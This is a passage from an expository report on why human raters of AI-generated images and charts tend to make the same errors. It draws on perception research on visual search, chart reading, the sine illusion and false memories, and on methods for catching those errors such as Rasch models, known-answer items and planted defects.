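In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a public website judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers between February and June 2024, judging 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

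On average, participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real photographs, but accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% on individual generated images and from 28% to 92% on individual photographs. Most people gave the same wrong answer on the hardest images of both kinds.

People can disagree about an image even when most of them make the same error. If only 32% of people recognize an image as AI-generated, two people would give the same answer about it 56% of the time, which would look like poor agreement. Yet a majority of 11 independent people would wrongly call it real about 90% of the time.

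Kamali and colleagues also sorted the visible flaws by type. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and merged limbs, and stylistic ones include waxy skin and a cinematic look. Functional flaws are details that could not work in the real world, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that blends into a jacket, or garbled writing. They marked these flaws in 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of people had identified correctly.

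Average accuracy was similar for all three types of flaw, at 64.1% on images with functional flaws, 65.0% with anatomical flaws and 64.9% with stylistic flaws. But functional flaws were more likely to leave people almost evenly divided. Accuracy was between 40% and 60% on 32.8% of the images with functional flaws, compared with 21.4% for anatomical and 22.4% for stylistic flaws. An agreement coefficient can reveal this kind of failure.

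People may not notice any of the flaws in a picture, even when it has several. One picture of a woman had a malformed hand, an implausible table, odd wall panels and an unnaturally soft face, but only 38% of people identified it as AI-generated. Another showed a lopsided tennis racket with slack strings, and 54% of people judged it correctly.

Participants also tended to mention different flaws than the researchers marked. About 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional problems, while the researchers found anatomical flaws in 51.4% of the images they marked and functional flaws in 58.7%. This suggests people look at bodies first and pay less attention to objects. The comparison is rough, however, because the comments were optional, a language model sorted them, and the researchers marked only the harder images.

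People made fewer of some of these errors when they had more time to look. Kamali and colleagues randomly limited how long each image stayed on the screen. Accuracy on generated images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds. Accuracy on images with functional flaws was 55% after one second and improved the most with unlimited time. Details on clothing and equipment are often away from the main subject, so people need longer to find them.

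People who saw the generated images for one second scored below chance on 43% of them. That fell to 17% with 20 seconds and stayed there with unlimited time, so more time would probably not help with the rest. Kamali and colleagues elsewhere describe this 17% as images that people misclassified at rates consistent with guessing. The group may therefore include images that divided people as well as images that misled most of them.

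The researchers selected the most realistic of over 3,000 generated images, and the models they used are now more than two years old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people miss a current model's errors. Evidence about the order in which people notice things is more likely to remain valid, since that order depends partly on where they look.

### "Is this fake?" and "Is this correct?"

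A grader already knows that an image is AI-generated and has to decide whether its contents are correct. The tests with Farid and Bravo's scenes and the 2019 street scenes come close to this task, because they measured whether people could recognize inconsistent geometry. Participants in the 2017 study instead decided whether a photograph had been altered, and visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website decided whether an image was AI-generated.

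A person can correctly identify a picture as fake without noticing the error that a grader would need to report. For example, a viewer may recognize a generated portrait of a tennis player by its waxy skin and never look at the faulty racket. Accuracy at identifying fakes would then overstate how often people detect faulty rackets. A viewer may also notice the racket's slack strings but still call the picture real, assuming that the player owns a worn-out racket.

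Response bias is even harder to generalize from the website to grading work. Visitors called 63% of images fake at the start, and this tendency weakened after a few pictures. They had reason to be suspicious because they had come to catch fakes, but a paid annotator who has just approved 50 images may be inclined to approve the next one. A developer would have to measure this bias on the grading task itself.

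People's trouble seeing small geometric errors should carry over better to AI-generated images, because it does not depend on where the image came from. If people cannot judge a shadow when someone has pointed it out, they are unlikely to do better when they must also check faces, text and the number of objects. Nightingale and colleagues make a similar prediction for casual viewing, but they have not tested professional graders, and practice might help.

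### Errors that people repeat

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, can measure how much of a person's error is random. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice. If misses are random, the rate of missing a target both times, M₁₂, equals the product of the two miss rates, M₁ × M₂. If people always miss the same targets, M₁₂ equals the smaller of the two miss rates.

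When the double-miss rate lies between these values, the researchers estimate the share of targets that the observer cannot find:

d = (M₁₂ − M₁M₂) / (1 − M₁ − M₂ + M₁₂)

This d is a proportion and is unrelated to d′. Suppose that an observer misses 20% of the targets each time and misses 10% both times. If all the misses were random, the observer would miss only 4% both times. The formula gives d = 0.06/0.70, so the observer could not find about 8.6% of the targets and missed others by chance.

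Li and colleagues found almost no repeatable misses when the letters were clear and white on a plain gray background. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was noisy, some misses were repeatable and others were not, and faint targets produced more of the repeatable ones. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe then tested whether the target or the whole display caused the repeatable misses (*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 2026). They showed 22 people displays that could contain two targets. When one target was faint and the other clear, people made an error on both showings of 17.8% of the displays, compared with 4.8% when both were clear. They tended to miss the same target both times, most often the faint one.

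These experiments only measured whether the same person would miss the same target again. Other people would probably miss a faint target too, since it is likely to be faint for everyone. The results suggest that multiple graders are more likely to miss a thin extra line in a dim part of an image than an obvious extra object that one of them happened to skip.

### Rare defects

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

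Later researchers found the effect in people other than the usual laboratory volunteers. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, observed it in people who had just learned to inspect luggage, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists studies of radiologists and drivers. The size of the effect varies greatly. It was only about five points in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, where people found 48.4% of targets at moderate prevalence and 43.5% at low prevalence.

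Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* drew on millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each was to recognize.

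Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people typically find fewer of them and also raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that people demand more evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner. If all raters demand more evidence when defects are rare, they will all lean toward passing defective images.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to lapses of attention instead. They had 60 participants search displays for a target that appeared in either 10% or 50% of them. Raters are unlikely to lose focus on the same images, so these misses would be closer to random error, and a second independent rater could catch many of them. Some errors from hasty responses may also be random. In some experiments, people who could correct their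 last answer no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones, but the effect persisted with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

A higher cutoff is hard to notice because it can make raters look more reliable even as they miss more defects. In a hypothetical batch, 5% of the images are defective and raters have a d′ of 2. Without bias, each rater detects 84% of the defects and wrongly flags 16% of the sound images. If the rarity of defects raises c to 1 while d′ stays the same, the detection rate falls to 50%, so raters miss three times as many defects, and the false alarm rate falls to 2%. Agreement between two raters rises from 73% to 93%, and kappa rises from 0.14 to 0.24.

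Graders could miss a larger share of defects as image models improve, because each batch will contain fewer of them. People who look for a common target and a rare one at the same time also miss the rare one more often, according to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. A grader who often finds malformed hands may therefore overlook an occasional clock with thirteen hours.

Researchers have had little success in removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts that included slowing people down and having two searchers work together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, but these bursts also led to more false alarms.

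## Which errors do most people make when they read charts and diagrams?

People who grade charts and diagrams can share two kinds of error. They can misjudge the drawing, for example by seeing a bar segment as shorter than it is. They can also see the drawing correctly but hold a false belief about its subject, such as that summer happens because Earth is closer to the Sun. Measuring the drawing can correct only the first kind of error.

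### Bars, slices and circles

Researchers can measure chart-reading errors with precision because each bar represents a known number. In *Graphical Perception*, Cleveland and McGill (1984) proposed that people read charts by making a few basic visual judgments, which they ranked from most to least accurate. Position along a common scale came first, and position on separate scales came second. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and color saturation.

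Two experiments tested how accurately people judge position, length and angle, each with 51 people in the final analysis. In the first, people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments, and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. If two bars stand on the same baseline, people can compare the positions of their tops. The upper segments of stacked bars start at different heights, so people have to compare their lengths. In the second experiment, people saw the same sets of five numbers as bar charts and as pie charts, and estimated each smaller value as a percentage of the largest.

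The table below gives approximate results in percentage points, converted from the base-2 logarithms in the paper.

| What people compared | Judgment | Typical error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars in the same group | Position | 2.5 | Not significant |
| Top segments of two stacked bars | Length | 5.0 | 1.8 too low |
| Two upper segments of one stacked bar | Length | 6.5 | 4.5 too low |
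| Bars in an ordinary bar chart | Position | 1.9 | Not significant |
| Slices of a pie chart | Angle | 3.9 | 2.4 too low |

The bias matters most for shared errors. When people compared two segments of the same stacked bar, they underestimated one segment's length as a percentage of the other's by 4.5 points on average. If a segment should be 40% as long as its neighbor, a rater with this bias would see a correct segment as 35.5%, and one drawn at 44.5% would look right.

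Length and angle judgments also produced most of the very large errors. In the first experiment, people were off by about 16 points or more in 136 of the 2,550 judgments, and errors this large were 5.3 times as frequent for lengths as for positions. In the second experiment, they were 7.3 times as frequent for pie slices as for bars.

Cleveland and McGill did not test area in these experiments. They ranked it below length partly because of earlier research on a power law of perception:

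p = k × a^α

Here a is the true size, p is the perceived size, and k and α are constants. For length, α is usually close to 1, so an object that is twice as long looks about twice as long. For area, α is usually lower. If it is 0.8, a circle with four times the area of another looks only about three times as large (4^0.8), and it would need 5.7 times the area to look four times as large. But α varies from person to person, so raters may be more alike in the direction of this error than in its size. A later paper, *An experiment in graphical perception*, did include area and found that area judgments were the least accurate, behind position, length, and angle and slope.

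This ranking does not hold for every task. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels*, McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) had people redraw charts with two, four or eight marks shortly after seeing them, and the ranking changed with the task and the number of marks. Davis, Pu and colleagues replicated and extended Cleveland and McGill's comparison experiment to study individuals, because a ranking based on an average observer may not fit each person. An average bias of 4.5 points could also come from a few people with large biases and many with small ones, in which case most raters would have a bias smaller than that average.

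### Average heights

Position judgments can also be biased. Xiong, Ceja and colleagues (2019), in *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs*, showed 12 students a line or a set of bars for half a second. The students then dragged a marker to the average height they remembered. In a frame 140 pixels high, they placed lines 4.5 pixels too low and bars 4.2 pixels too high, errors of about 3% of the frame's height.

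The bias was just as large when the line was flat or the bars were all the same height, so it did not come from difficulty in calculating an average. It also did not shrink over the 576 trials. When two lines appeared together, the students remembered each one as about 2 pixels closer to the other than when it appeared alone. Xiong and colleagues call this "perceptual pull".

A grader can usually keep looking at the chart, so these results from memory may overstate the problem. The direction of the bias may also depend on the shape of the bars. *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts* (Knittel, Awuah and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which people underestimated the height of tall, narrow bars and overestimated that of short, wide ones. Xiong and colleagues likewise suggest that people may have placed their bars too high because the whole set of bars was much wider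 than tall.

Moritz, Padilla and colleagues (2023) report in *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* that people's estimates of a line's average lean toward the parts where it varies most. A jagged week takes up more line than a calm week, and the estimates lean as they would if people gave equal weight to each stretch of line instead of each day. The bias was smallest when the chart showed separate points at equal time intervals. A rater who checks a caption such as "sales averaged 50 units a day" by eye could reject a correct average if sales varied most when they were highest.

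### Gaps between two lines

When people read the gap between two lines on a chart, such as the profit between a revenue line and a cost line, they tend to judge the shortest distance between the lines instead of the vertical distance. The shortest distance is smaller where the lines are steep, so the gap looks too narrow there. This is the sine illusion, named after a drawing of equal vertical lines along a sine wave, in which the lines on the steep parts of the wave look shorter than those at the peaks and troughs.

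Cleveland and McGill thought the effect was so strong that a few examples could establish it without an experiment. One was William Playfair's 18th-century chart of England's trade with the East Indies. The trade deficit rose and fell sharply around 1760, but readers can easily miss this because both curves are steep there. A separate graph of the deficit makes the change obvious.

Vanderplas and Hofmann (2015), in *Signs of the Sine Illusion*, used the geometry of the illusion to work out a correction. If two parallel lines have a vertical gap g and a slope s, the shortest distance between them is

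g / √(1 + s²)

The illusion depends on the slope as drawn, so it will be stronger when the same data are plotted in a tall, narrow chart than in a short, wide one.

Suppose a developer asks for a chart of a company whose revenue and costs are flat in the first year and rise steeply in the second, while profit stays at $10 million. The vertical scale is one millimeter per million dollars, and in the second year both lines rise two millimeters for every millimeter across. In a correct chart, the vertical gap between the lines is 10 millimeters in both years. But the shortest distance between them falls from 10 millimeters to about 4.5 (10/√5), so profit seems to drop by more than half. A rater who trusts this impression will reject a correct chart.

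The vertical gap in the second year would have to be 22.4 millimeters for the shortest distance to stay at 10 millimeters. That would show a profit of $22.4 million, but a rater who judges by the shortest distance would see no change and accept the chart.

Vanderplas and Hofmann found that the correction formula overstates the illusion for most people. In their study, which had 125 participants and 1,210 valid trials, people adjusted vertical lines along a sine curve until the lines looked equal. Participants typically applied about 14% of the full correction when the lines began at equal lengths, and kept about 67% of it when the lines began fully corrected. They therefore tended to prefer lines of unequal length to equal ones.

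If the same range applied to the profit chart, a second-year gap of 11.8 to 18.3 millimeters would look about the same as the first year's 10-millimeter gap. Raters might then accept a chart in which profit had risen to $15 million. This estimate is rough because the participants compared separate vertical lines, not the gap between two curves.

Knittel and colleagues tested the illusion by showing people pairs of lines and asking which of two points had the larger gap between the lines. The 31 people who completed the study gave 50,777 usable answers. When the larger gap was where the lines were less steep, the illusion favored the correct answer, and people were right 89% of the time. Accuracy fell to 61% when the larger gap was in the steeper part.

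The illusion had this effect even though the differences in the second group were mostly larger. In that group, the larger gap was 25% to 100% wider than the smaller one, compared with 33% in the first group. At 61% accuracy, a majority vote would often give the right answer. But people did worse as the two gaps became more similar, and the illusion had a much stronger effect when they differed by less than 30%. The 61% average could therefore include charts that most people misread.

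Gridlines raised overall accuracy from 66.5% to 72.1%, while dotted lines lowered it to 61.2%. But gridlines made people less accurate when the illusion favored the right answer. Knittel and colleagues suspect that people with gridlines relied less on the illusion and instead made ordinary mistakes in comparing lengths.

The same illusion can hide changes in how much data vary around a steep trend. Vanderplas and Hofmann use the example of US gas prices, which fell sharply in late 2008. The prices of different types of gasoline seem close together during the drop, but they varied more in October 2008 than in the preceding months. They also note that the illusion disappears when people consider only two of the vertical lines at a time, so a rater may do better by covering the rest of the chart.

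### Mirrors, bicycles and logos

Careful measurement doesn't help a rater who has the wrong idea of what a diagram should show. One mistaken belief is that someone walking past a mirror can see their own reflection before reaching its edge. Nightingale and colleagues credit Croucher, Bertamini and Hecht with the experiment that revealed this belief. Croucher and colleagues found the same "early error" in a range of similar diagrams.

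Light leaves a flat mirror at the same angle at which it arrives. Light from the walker's face therefore returns to the walker's eyes only if it hits the glass head-on, which can happen only once the walker is level with the mirror. The walker can see other things earlier, such as a person standing one meter past the mirror's near edge when the walker is one meter before it and both are the same distance from the wall. People may apply their everyday experience of seeing other things in mirrors to their own reflection, but the experiment does not establish why they make the mistake.

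A correct diagram would mark the mirror's edge as the place where the walker first sees the reflection. A rater who makes the early error would think this point is too late and prefer a diagram that marks an earlier, impossible one. Everyday use of mirrors may not correct this belief. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that people can use a real mirror without understanding how it works because it gives them visual information that a diagram lacks.

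People also misunderstand objects they see often. *The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) found frequent, serious mistakes in people's knowledge of basic bicycle design. For example, some people thought the chain went around the front wheel as well as the back one, which would stop the front wheel from turning freely to steer. A rater with this belief could pass an impossible bicycle and mark down a correct one for a "missing" section of chain.

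Lack of exposure does not explain these mistakes well. Isegoria's *Can you draw a bicycle?* (2020) quotes Lawson on more than 200 students and parents who took the test. Over 96% had learned to cycle as children and 52% owned a bicycle, although about 85% rarely or never cycled. Mistakes were less common with a real bicycle in view, but some people still made them. A reference picture might therefore reduce such grading errors but not eliminate them.

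A mistake can be common even if most people don't make it. If a third of raters think that a bicycle's chain goes around both wheels, most members of a randomly chosen panel of three will share that belief about 26% of the time. A larger panel would usually correct the error.

Logos and cartoon characters provide clearer examples of errors that most people make. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories Across People*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) showed 100 adults correct and altered versions of familiar images and asked them to pick the correct one. According to PsyPost's *Scientists are closer to understanding the Mandela effect*, most participants wrongly chose the picture of Pikachu, a yellow cartoon animal, that had a black tip on its tail. Many people also falsely remember the man from the Monopoly board game wearing a monocle.

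Only 7 of the 40 images produced a specific false memory that many participants shared, according to Cosmos' *Probing false memories*. Prasad and Bainbridge found no viewing differences that could explain these shared errors. An independent group repeated their first experiment, and Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* lists all ten findings it tested as replicated.

Participants were confident when they chose the wrong version of an image, and they considered the images very familiar, according to The Conversation's *New study seeks to explain the Mandela effect*. They still chose the wrong version a few minutes after seeing the correct one, and they included the same false details when they drew the images from memory. Raters with the same false memory might reject a correct Pikachu because its tail has no black tip. Showing them the correct picture beforehand may not prevent this mistake, so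 it would be safer to keep the picture on the screen while they grade.

### When raters have the answer backward

In the experiments with shadows and reflections, most people could barely tell correct scenes from incorrect ones. False beliefs can be worse, because raters may notice the relevant detail and draw the wrong conclusion every time.

Suppose that half the diagrams in a batch are correct and half match a common false belief. If 90% of raters hold this belief and 10% know the truth, the average detection rate is 10% and the average false alarm rate is 90%. Using these averages,

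d′ = z(0.10) − z(0.90) = −2.6

The negative d′ means that raters flag correct diagrams more often than faulty ones. Two randomly chosen raters would agree on 82% of the diagrams, with a kappa of 0.64. If 90% of raters knew the truth and 10% held the false belief, agreement and kappa would be the same, but d′ would be +2.6.

Raters who approve too many images let faulty ones through, but they are also less likely to reject correct ones. A developer can sometimes correct for this by telling them to be stricter. This wouldn't help with raters who believe that a bicycle chain goes around both wheels, because they would reject correct images of bicycles even more firmly.

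### Grading of AI-generated charts and diagrams

People who grade generated charts could make both kinds of error. The agreement statistic for the *ImagenWorld* annotators is based on their overall scores, so it doesn't show how well they read plotted values. To find a bar that all three annotators misread, a developer would have to compare the chart with the numbers it was supposed to show.

Printed numbers in a chart are easier to check than bar heights. A rater can compare a number with the prompt by reading both, but has to notice by eye when a bar is the wrong height for its number. Cleveland and McGill's results suggest that a mismatch of five percentage points would be easier to notice between neighboring bars than between segments of a stacked bar. However, their participants made quick judgments without measuring, so a careful grader could do better.

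### Do experts share fewer of these errors?

Expertise seems to help more with false beliefs than with visual judgments. Cleveland and McGill compared people in technical jobs with a group of women, mostly housewives, with little technical experience, and detected no difference in accuracy. They thought this unsurprising because people make such basic visual judgments every day. In Lawson's study, bicycle experts made fewer mistakes than other people but still made some.

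Both studies tested how people read charts or understand objects, not how they grade AI-generated images, so they provide only indirect evidence about grading. They suggest that a developer needs to match annotators' expertise to the subject of the image. For example, a bicycle mechanic would be more likely to know where the chain goes than an annotator with a postgraduate degree in computer vision, but might underestimate a segment of a stacked bar as much as anyone else.

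## Do qualification tests and known-answer items catch shared errors?

Agreement statistics compare raters only with one another, so developers also test raters against answers they believe are correct. These tests can reveal an error that every rater makes, but only if those answers don't contain the same error.

### How developers check raters

A developer usually trains raters on the grading criteria and then gives them a qualification test, a short set of images that they must grade well enough to get the job. During the real work, the developer mixes in known-answer items, which are images with a recorded correct answer. Raters don't know which images are tests.

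*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough process for training and qualifying annotators. The benchmark, from KlingAI Research, tests whether image models get facts right, such as whether a drawing of a convex lens shows parallel rays of light converging. Annotators first learned the scoring rules and common borderline cases. They then graded a pilot batch, discussed their disagreements to refine the rules, and had to pass a qualification test against reference annotations.

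In the main evaluation, three annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, without seeing one another's scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72. All three gave the same score 57% of the time. Their scores differed by more than one point 12.8% of the time, and only these cases went to review.

The process should remove many individual mistakes, but a shared error could pass through every step. Annotators who discuss a disagreement may settle on the wrong answer and write it into the rules. The qualification test would repeat any error in the reference annotations, and Yu and colleagues don't say who made those annotations when they describe the test. Reviewers would never see a defect that all three annotators missed, because the procedure accepts unanimous scores without review.

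The annotators also saw an AI judge's answers to a checklist about each image. In a separate check of 480 images, this judge caught only 80% of the checklist failures that people had marked. If the judge misses an error, all three annotators see the same wrong answer. This matters most for the overall satisfaction score, because annotators are not supposed to lower the image-quality score for a factual error alone.

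To check how consistent human labels were, Yu and colleagues had five people label 288 checklist items. All five gave the same label to 238 items, 190 of which they passed. Any defect that all five missed would be among those 190.

A test with a reliable answer can still measure the wrong skill. In *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 191 annotators graded AI-generated illustrations of classical Chinese poems. Before grading an image, annotators chose which of four poems it illustrated. The researchers knew the answer because they had generated the image from one of the poems, and they required a minimum accuracy on this task as one of their quality checks.

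This check can catch people who answer at random, but an annotator can recognize a poem without noticing stray writing in the picture, which the prompts had forbidden. When Hu and colleagues compared the annotators' reports of leaked poem text with an image-by-image inspection, they found that the annotators had missed 20 cases and wrongly reported 12. Most images had only one annotator, so these figures don't show whether other people would have missed the same cases.

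### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Developers can also adjust scores statistically. The usual tool in language exams is the many-facet Rasch model, which the statistician John Michael Linacre set out in 1989. Myford and Wolfe, in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, explain how researchers can use it to study differences between raters. Applied to images, the model is

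ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives image n a score of k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of a score one point lower. θₙ is the quality of the image, βᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion, and αⱼ is the severity of the rater. τₖ is the difficulty of scoring k instead of k − 1.

Suppose a rater of average severity is equally likely to give an image a 3 or a 4. For a rater whose α is higher by 1, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37 (1/e), so when this rater gives one of those two scores, it will be a 4 27% of the time.

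In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes applies the model to a German writing exam. Eighteen trained raters scored 307 essays on a scale from 2 to 5. After adjustment for differences between the essays, the most severe rater's average was 3.00 and the most lenient rater's was 4.23. The model can correct this serious unfairness when different people grade different work by giving each essay a "fair score", the score that a rater of average severity would have given.

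But the model cannot show that all the raters are too lenient. If an analyst adds the same number to every image's quality and every rater's severity, the two changes cancel and the predicted scores stay the same. The ratings therefore fit good images with strict raters just as well as worse images with lenient ones. Eckes resolves this by setting the average severity to zero. If every rater gives half a point too much, the rater of average severity does too, and the fair scores are half a point too high.

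In the earlier example of 1,000 images, all the raters miss subtle defects equally often. The model would estimate the same severity for each of them and leave the error in place. Suppose another rater joins and catches 95% of the subtle defects. This rater flags 41% of the images, compared with 32% for the others, so the model would treat this rater as severe and adjust for that severity.

The newcomer might also appear inconsistent. The Council of Europe chapter uses fit statistics to find raters who give unexpected scores, and a flag on an image that everyone else passed is unexpected. A developer who relied on these statistics might retrain the only rater who noticed the subtle defects.

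An adjustment for severity also treats a rater as equally strict about every image, although a rater may be good at spotting extra fingers and poor at spotting wrong shadows. Analysts can add terms for such patterns, but without outside answers they are still comparing each rater with the rest of the group.

The model can measure a whole group's leniency if the developer knows the true quality of some images and fixes θ for them. Eckes and Jin (2021) allow for this when they describe severity as relative to either a group of raters or benchmark ratings. The benchmark ratings must not share the group's error.

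### Where the known answers come from

A cheap way to make known-answer items is to have a panel grade some images and record the majority answer. If the panel shares an error, raters who also make it will score better than raters who don't.

A large panel would mark the 300 images with obvious defects as defective and the other 700 as sound, including the 100 with subtle defects. A typical rater would match the panel's answers 95% of the time, while a perfectly accurate rater would score 90% because they would disagree with the panel on all 100 subtle defects.

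Suppose the developer turns this into a qualification test of 50 images in the same proportions, with a pass mark of 46. A perfectly accurate rater scores 45 and fails, while typical raters pass about 90% of the time. If 90 typical and 10 perfectly accurate raters apply, the developer will hire about 81 of the typical raters and reject all 10 who can see the subtle defects.

Tests like this may also change how raters work. Linacre's *Rater misbehavior* describes "playing it safe", when a rater tries to stay close to the other raters' scores instead of judging independently. Raters who can lose their jobs for contradicting the majority have a reason to do this even when they notice a defect.

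Experts are a better source of answers if they don't make the same mistake as ordinary raters. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a way to compare the two groups, called cross-replication reliability. It works like kappa, except that each pair consists of one person from each group. To estimate how well one group's combined answers match the other's, the analyst divides the result by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas.

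If the experts catch 95% of the subtle defects in the 1,000 images, the cross-group kappa is 0.62 and the adjusted figure is 0.79. If they instead miss 95% of those defects, as the raters do, the adjusted figure is 1.00. A developer who treated the experts' answers as the truth would then wrongly conclude that the raters' combined answers were perfect.

Some answers can come from sources other than the raters, such as the numbers behind a chart. For factual subjects, Yu and colleagues had a language model check uncertain facts in encyclopedias and other authoritative sources, and people reviewed the resulting notes. The note for a Japanese torii gate lists its parts and specifies that an image of a Chinese archway should fail.

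Notes like this can correct a false belief about what an image should show. They help less when people overlook details in the image, because someone still has to compare it with the note.

### Planting defects on purpose

A developer can avoid this problem by putting the defects into the images. For example, the developer could remove a finger from a generated hand, swap two labels on a diagram, or draw one bar of a chart 10% too tall. The recorded answer then comes from the change, so it stays correct even if nobody notices the defect. The earlier experiments with shadows and reflections worked this way.

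A fairly small sample of planted defects can reveal a very low detection rate. Suppose raters find none of 60 planted defects of one kind. If their true detection rate is x, the probability of this result is (1 − x)⁶⁰, which is 5% when x is about 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the detection rate is below about 5%.

This calculation assumes 60 separate defects. If three raters each look at the same 20 defects, they also give 60 answers, but they may tend to miss the same ones. In the worst case, all three always give the same answer, so the 60 answers count as only 20 and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

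To look for shared errors, the developer should have several people grade each planted defect and count the defects that all of them miss. In the 1,000 images, raters detect 72.5% of all defects. If three raters missed defects independently at that rate, all three would miss about 2% of them (0.275³). But all three miss about 21%, because they nearly always miss the same subtle ones. With 80 planted defects in the same proportions, all three would miss about 17, compared with about two if their errors were independent.

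Sound images for known-answer items must be chosen as carefully as defective ones. A chart that a program draws from a table can be correct by construction, but a generated photograph may contain defects that nobody has noticed. Suppose the developer's sound controls are the 700 images that raters usually pass, 100 of which have subtle defects. A perfectly accurate rater would flag those 100, and the developer would record a false alarm rate of 14%.

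### Estimating how many defects raters missed

Once a developer knows how raters perform on the controls, the same figures can correct their results on the real batch. Let p be the true share of defective images, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Raters flag a share D of the defective images and a share F of the sound ones, so the total share of images they flag is

q = pD + (1 − p)F

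Solving for p gives

p = (q − F) / (D − F)

In words, the true rate equals the observed rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

Raters flag 32% of the 1,000 images, and their false alarm rate is 5%. If the controls contain obvious and subtle defects in the same proportions as the batch, the measured detection rate is 72.5%. The corrected estimate is (0.32 − 0.05)/(0.725 − 0.05), or 40%, which matches the true rate. The table below shows how the estimate changes with other controls.

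| Defects in the controls | Measured detection rate | Estimated share of defective images |
|---|---|---|
| Three obvious for each subtle one | 72.5% | 40% |
| Obvious only | 95% | 30% |
| Equal numbers of obvious and subtle | 50% | 60% |
| Subtle only | 5% | No estimate, because D − F is 0 |

If the controls contain only obvious defects, the correction removes the false alarms and adds back the few obvious defects that raters missed. It doesn't account for the subtle defects, so the developer gets a precise-looking estimate of 30% that is too low. If the controls contain too many subtle defects, the estimate is too high. To choose the right proportions, the developer would need to know how common each kind of defect is in the batch, including the kind that raters don't see.

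This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each produce defects in 20% of their images, but one model's defects are all obvious and the other's are all subtle. Raters flag 23% of the first model's images and 5% of the second's. If the developer corrects both figures using controls with equal numbers of obvious and subtle defects, the corrected estimates are 40% and 0%.

A small number of controls leaves uncertainty, even if they are well chosen. If raters find 29 of 40 planted defects, the measured detection rate is 72.5%, but its 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 84%. The corrected share of defective images could be from 34% to 52%, even if the other two rates were exact. The formula also gives only a total for the batch, so it doesn't identify the images that raters wrongly passed.

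### A test with known labels

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used known-answer items to check one volunteer who was looking for wrong labels in ImageNet and related image collections. Researchers use these collections to test programs that name the object in a picture. The volunteer judged the labels on 450 items as correct, wrong or unclear. Thirty of the items were controls, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones.

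The volunteer gave a definite answer on 29 controls, rejecting none of the 15 correct labels but accepting 4 of the 14 wrong ones (29%). Guo also repeated 20 items without telling the volunteer. On the 12 that received a definite answer both times, the two answers always matched. A check based only on repeated items would therefore not have revealed that the volunteer was accepting wrong labels.

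Guo cautions that the test had few controls and only one annotator, a volunteer who marked 28% of all items as unclear. With 14 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for the share the volunteer accepted is roughly 8% to 58%. With one annotator, the test also can't show whether other people would accept the same labels.

The recorded answers came from people too. Two research teams had relabeled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and Guo chose controls on which both teams agreed. The teams used different methods, which makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Images on which both teams agree may also be easier than average, so the volunteer might miss more wrong labels on other images.

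In one group of images, the volunteer judged 41% of the labels to be wrong. Correcting for the defective controls the volunteer missed raised this to 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 90%. With only 14 defective controls, the interval is too wide for a developer to conclude much.

Guo also tested whether a correction based on one set of images works on another. Two AI judges looked for wrong labels, and Guo counted a label as wrong only if both flagged it. This gave an error rate of about 17% on one sample, while the human relabeling gave a true rate of 32.4%. Guo then corrected the 17% figure using the judges' error rates on other sets of ImageNet images.

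The table gives the results. The false alarm rates follow from the other figures that Guo reports.

| Images used as controls | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 47% | 3% | 32.4% |
| Images that eight image classifiers all got wrong | 66% | 14% | 5.8% |
| Images chosen by a rule like the sample's | 72% | 8% | 14.1% |

The hard controls worked much worse than the random ones, even though the sample itself consisted of images that a classifier had found hard. The judges caught more of the wrong labels in the hard controls than in the sample, where they caught only 40%. They also rejected more of the correct labels in the hard controls, and both differences lowered the estimate.

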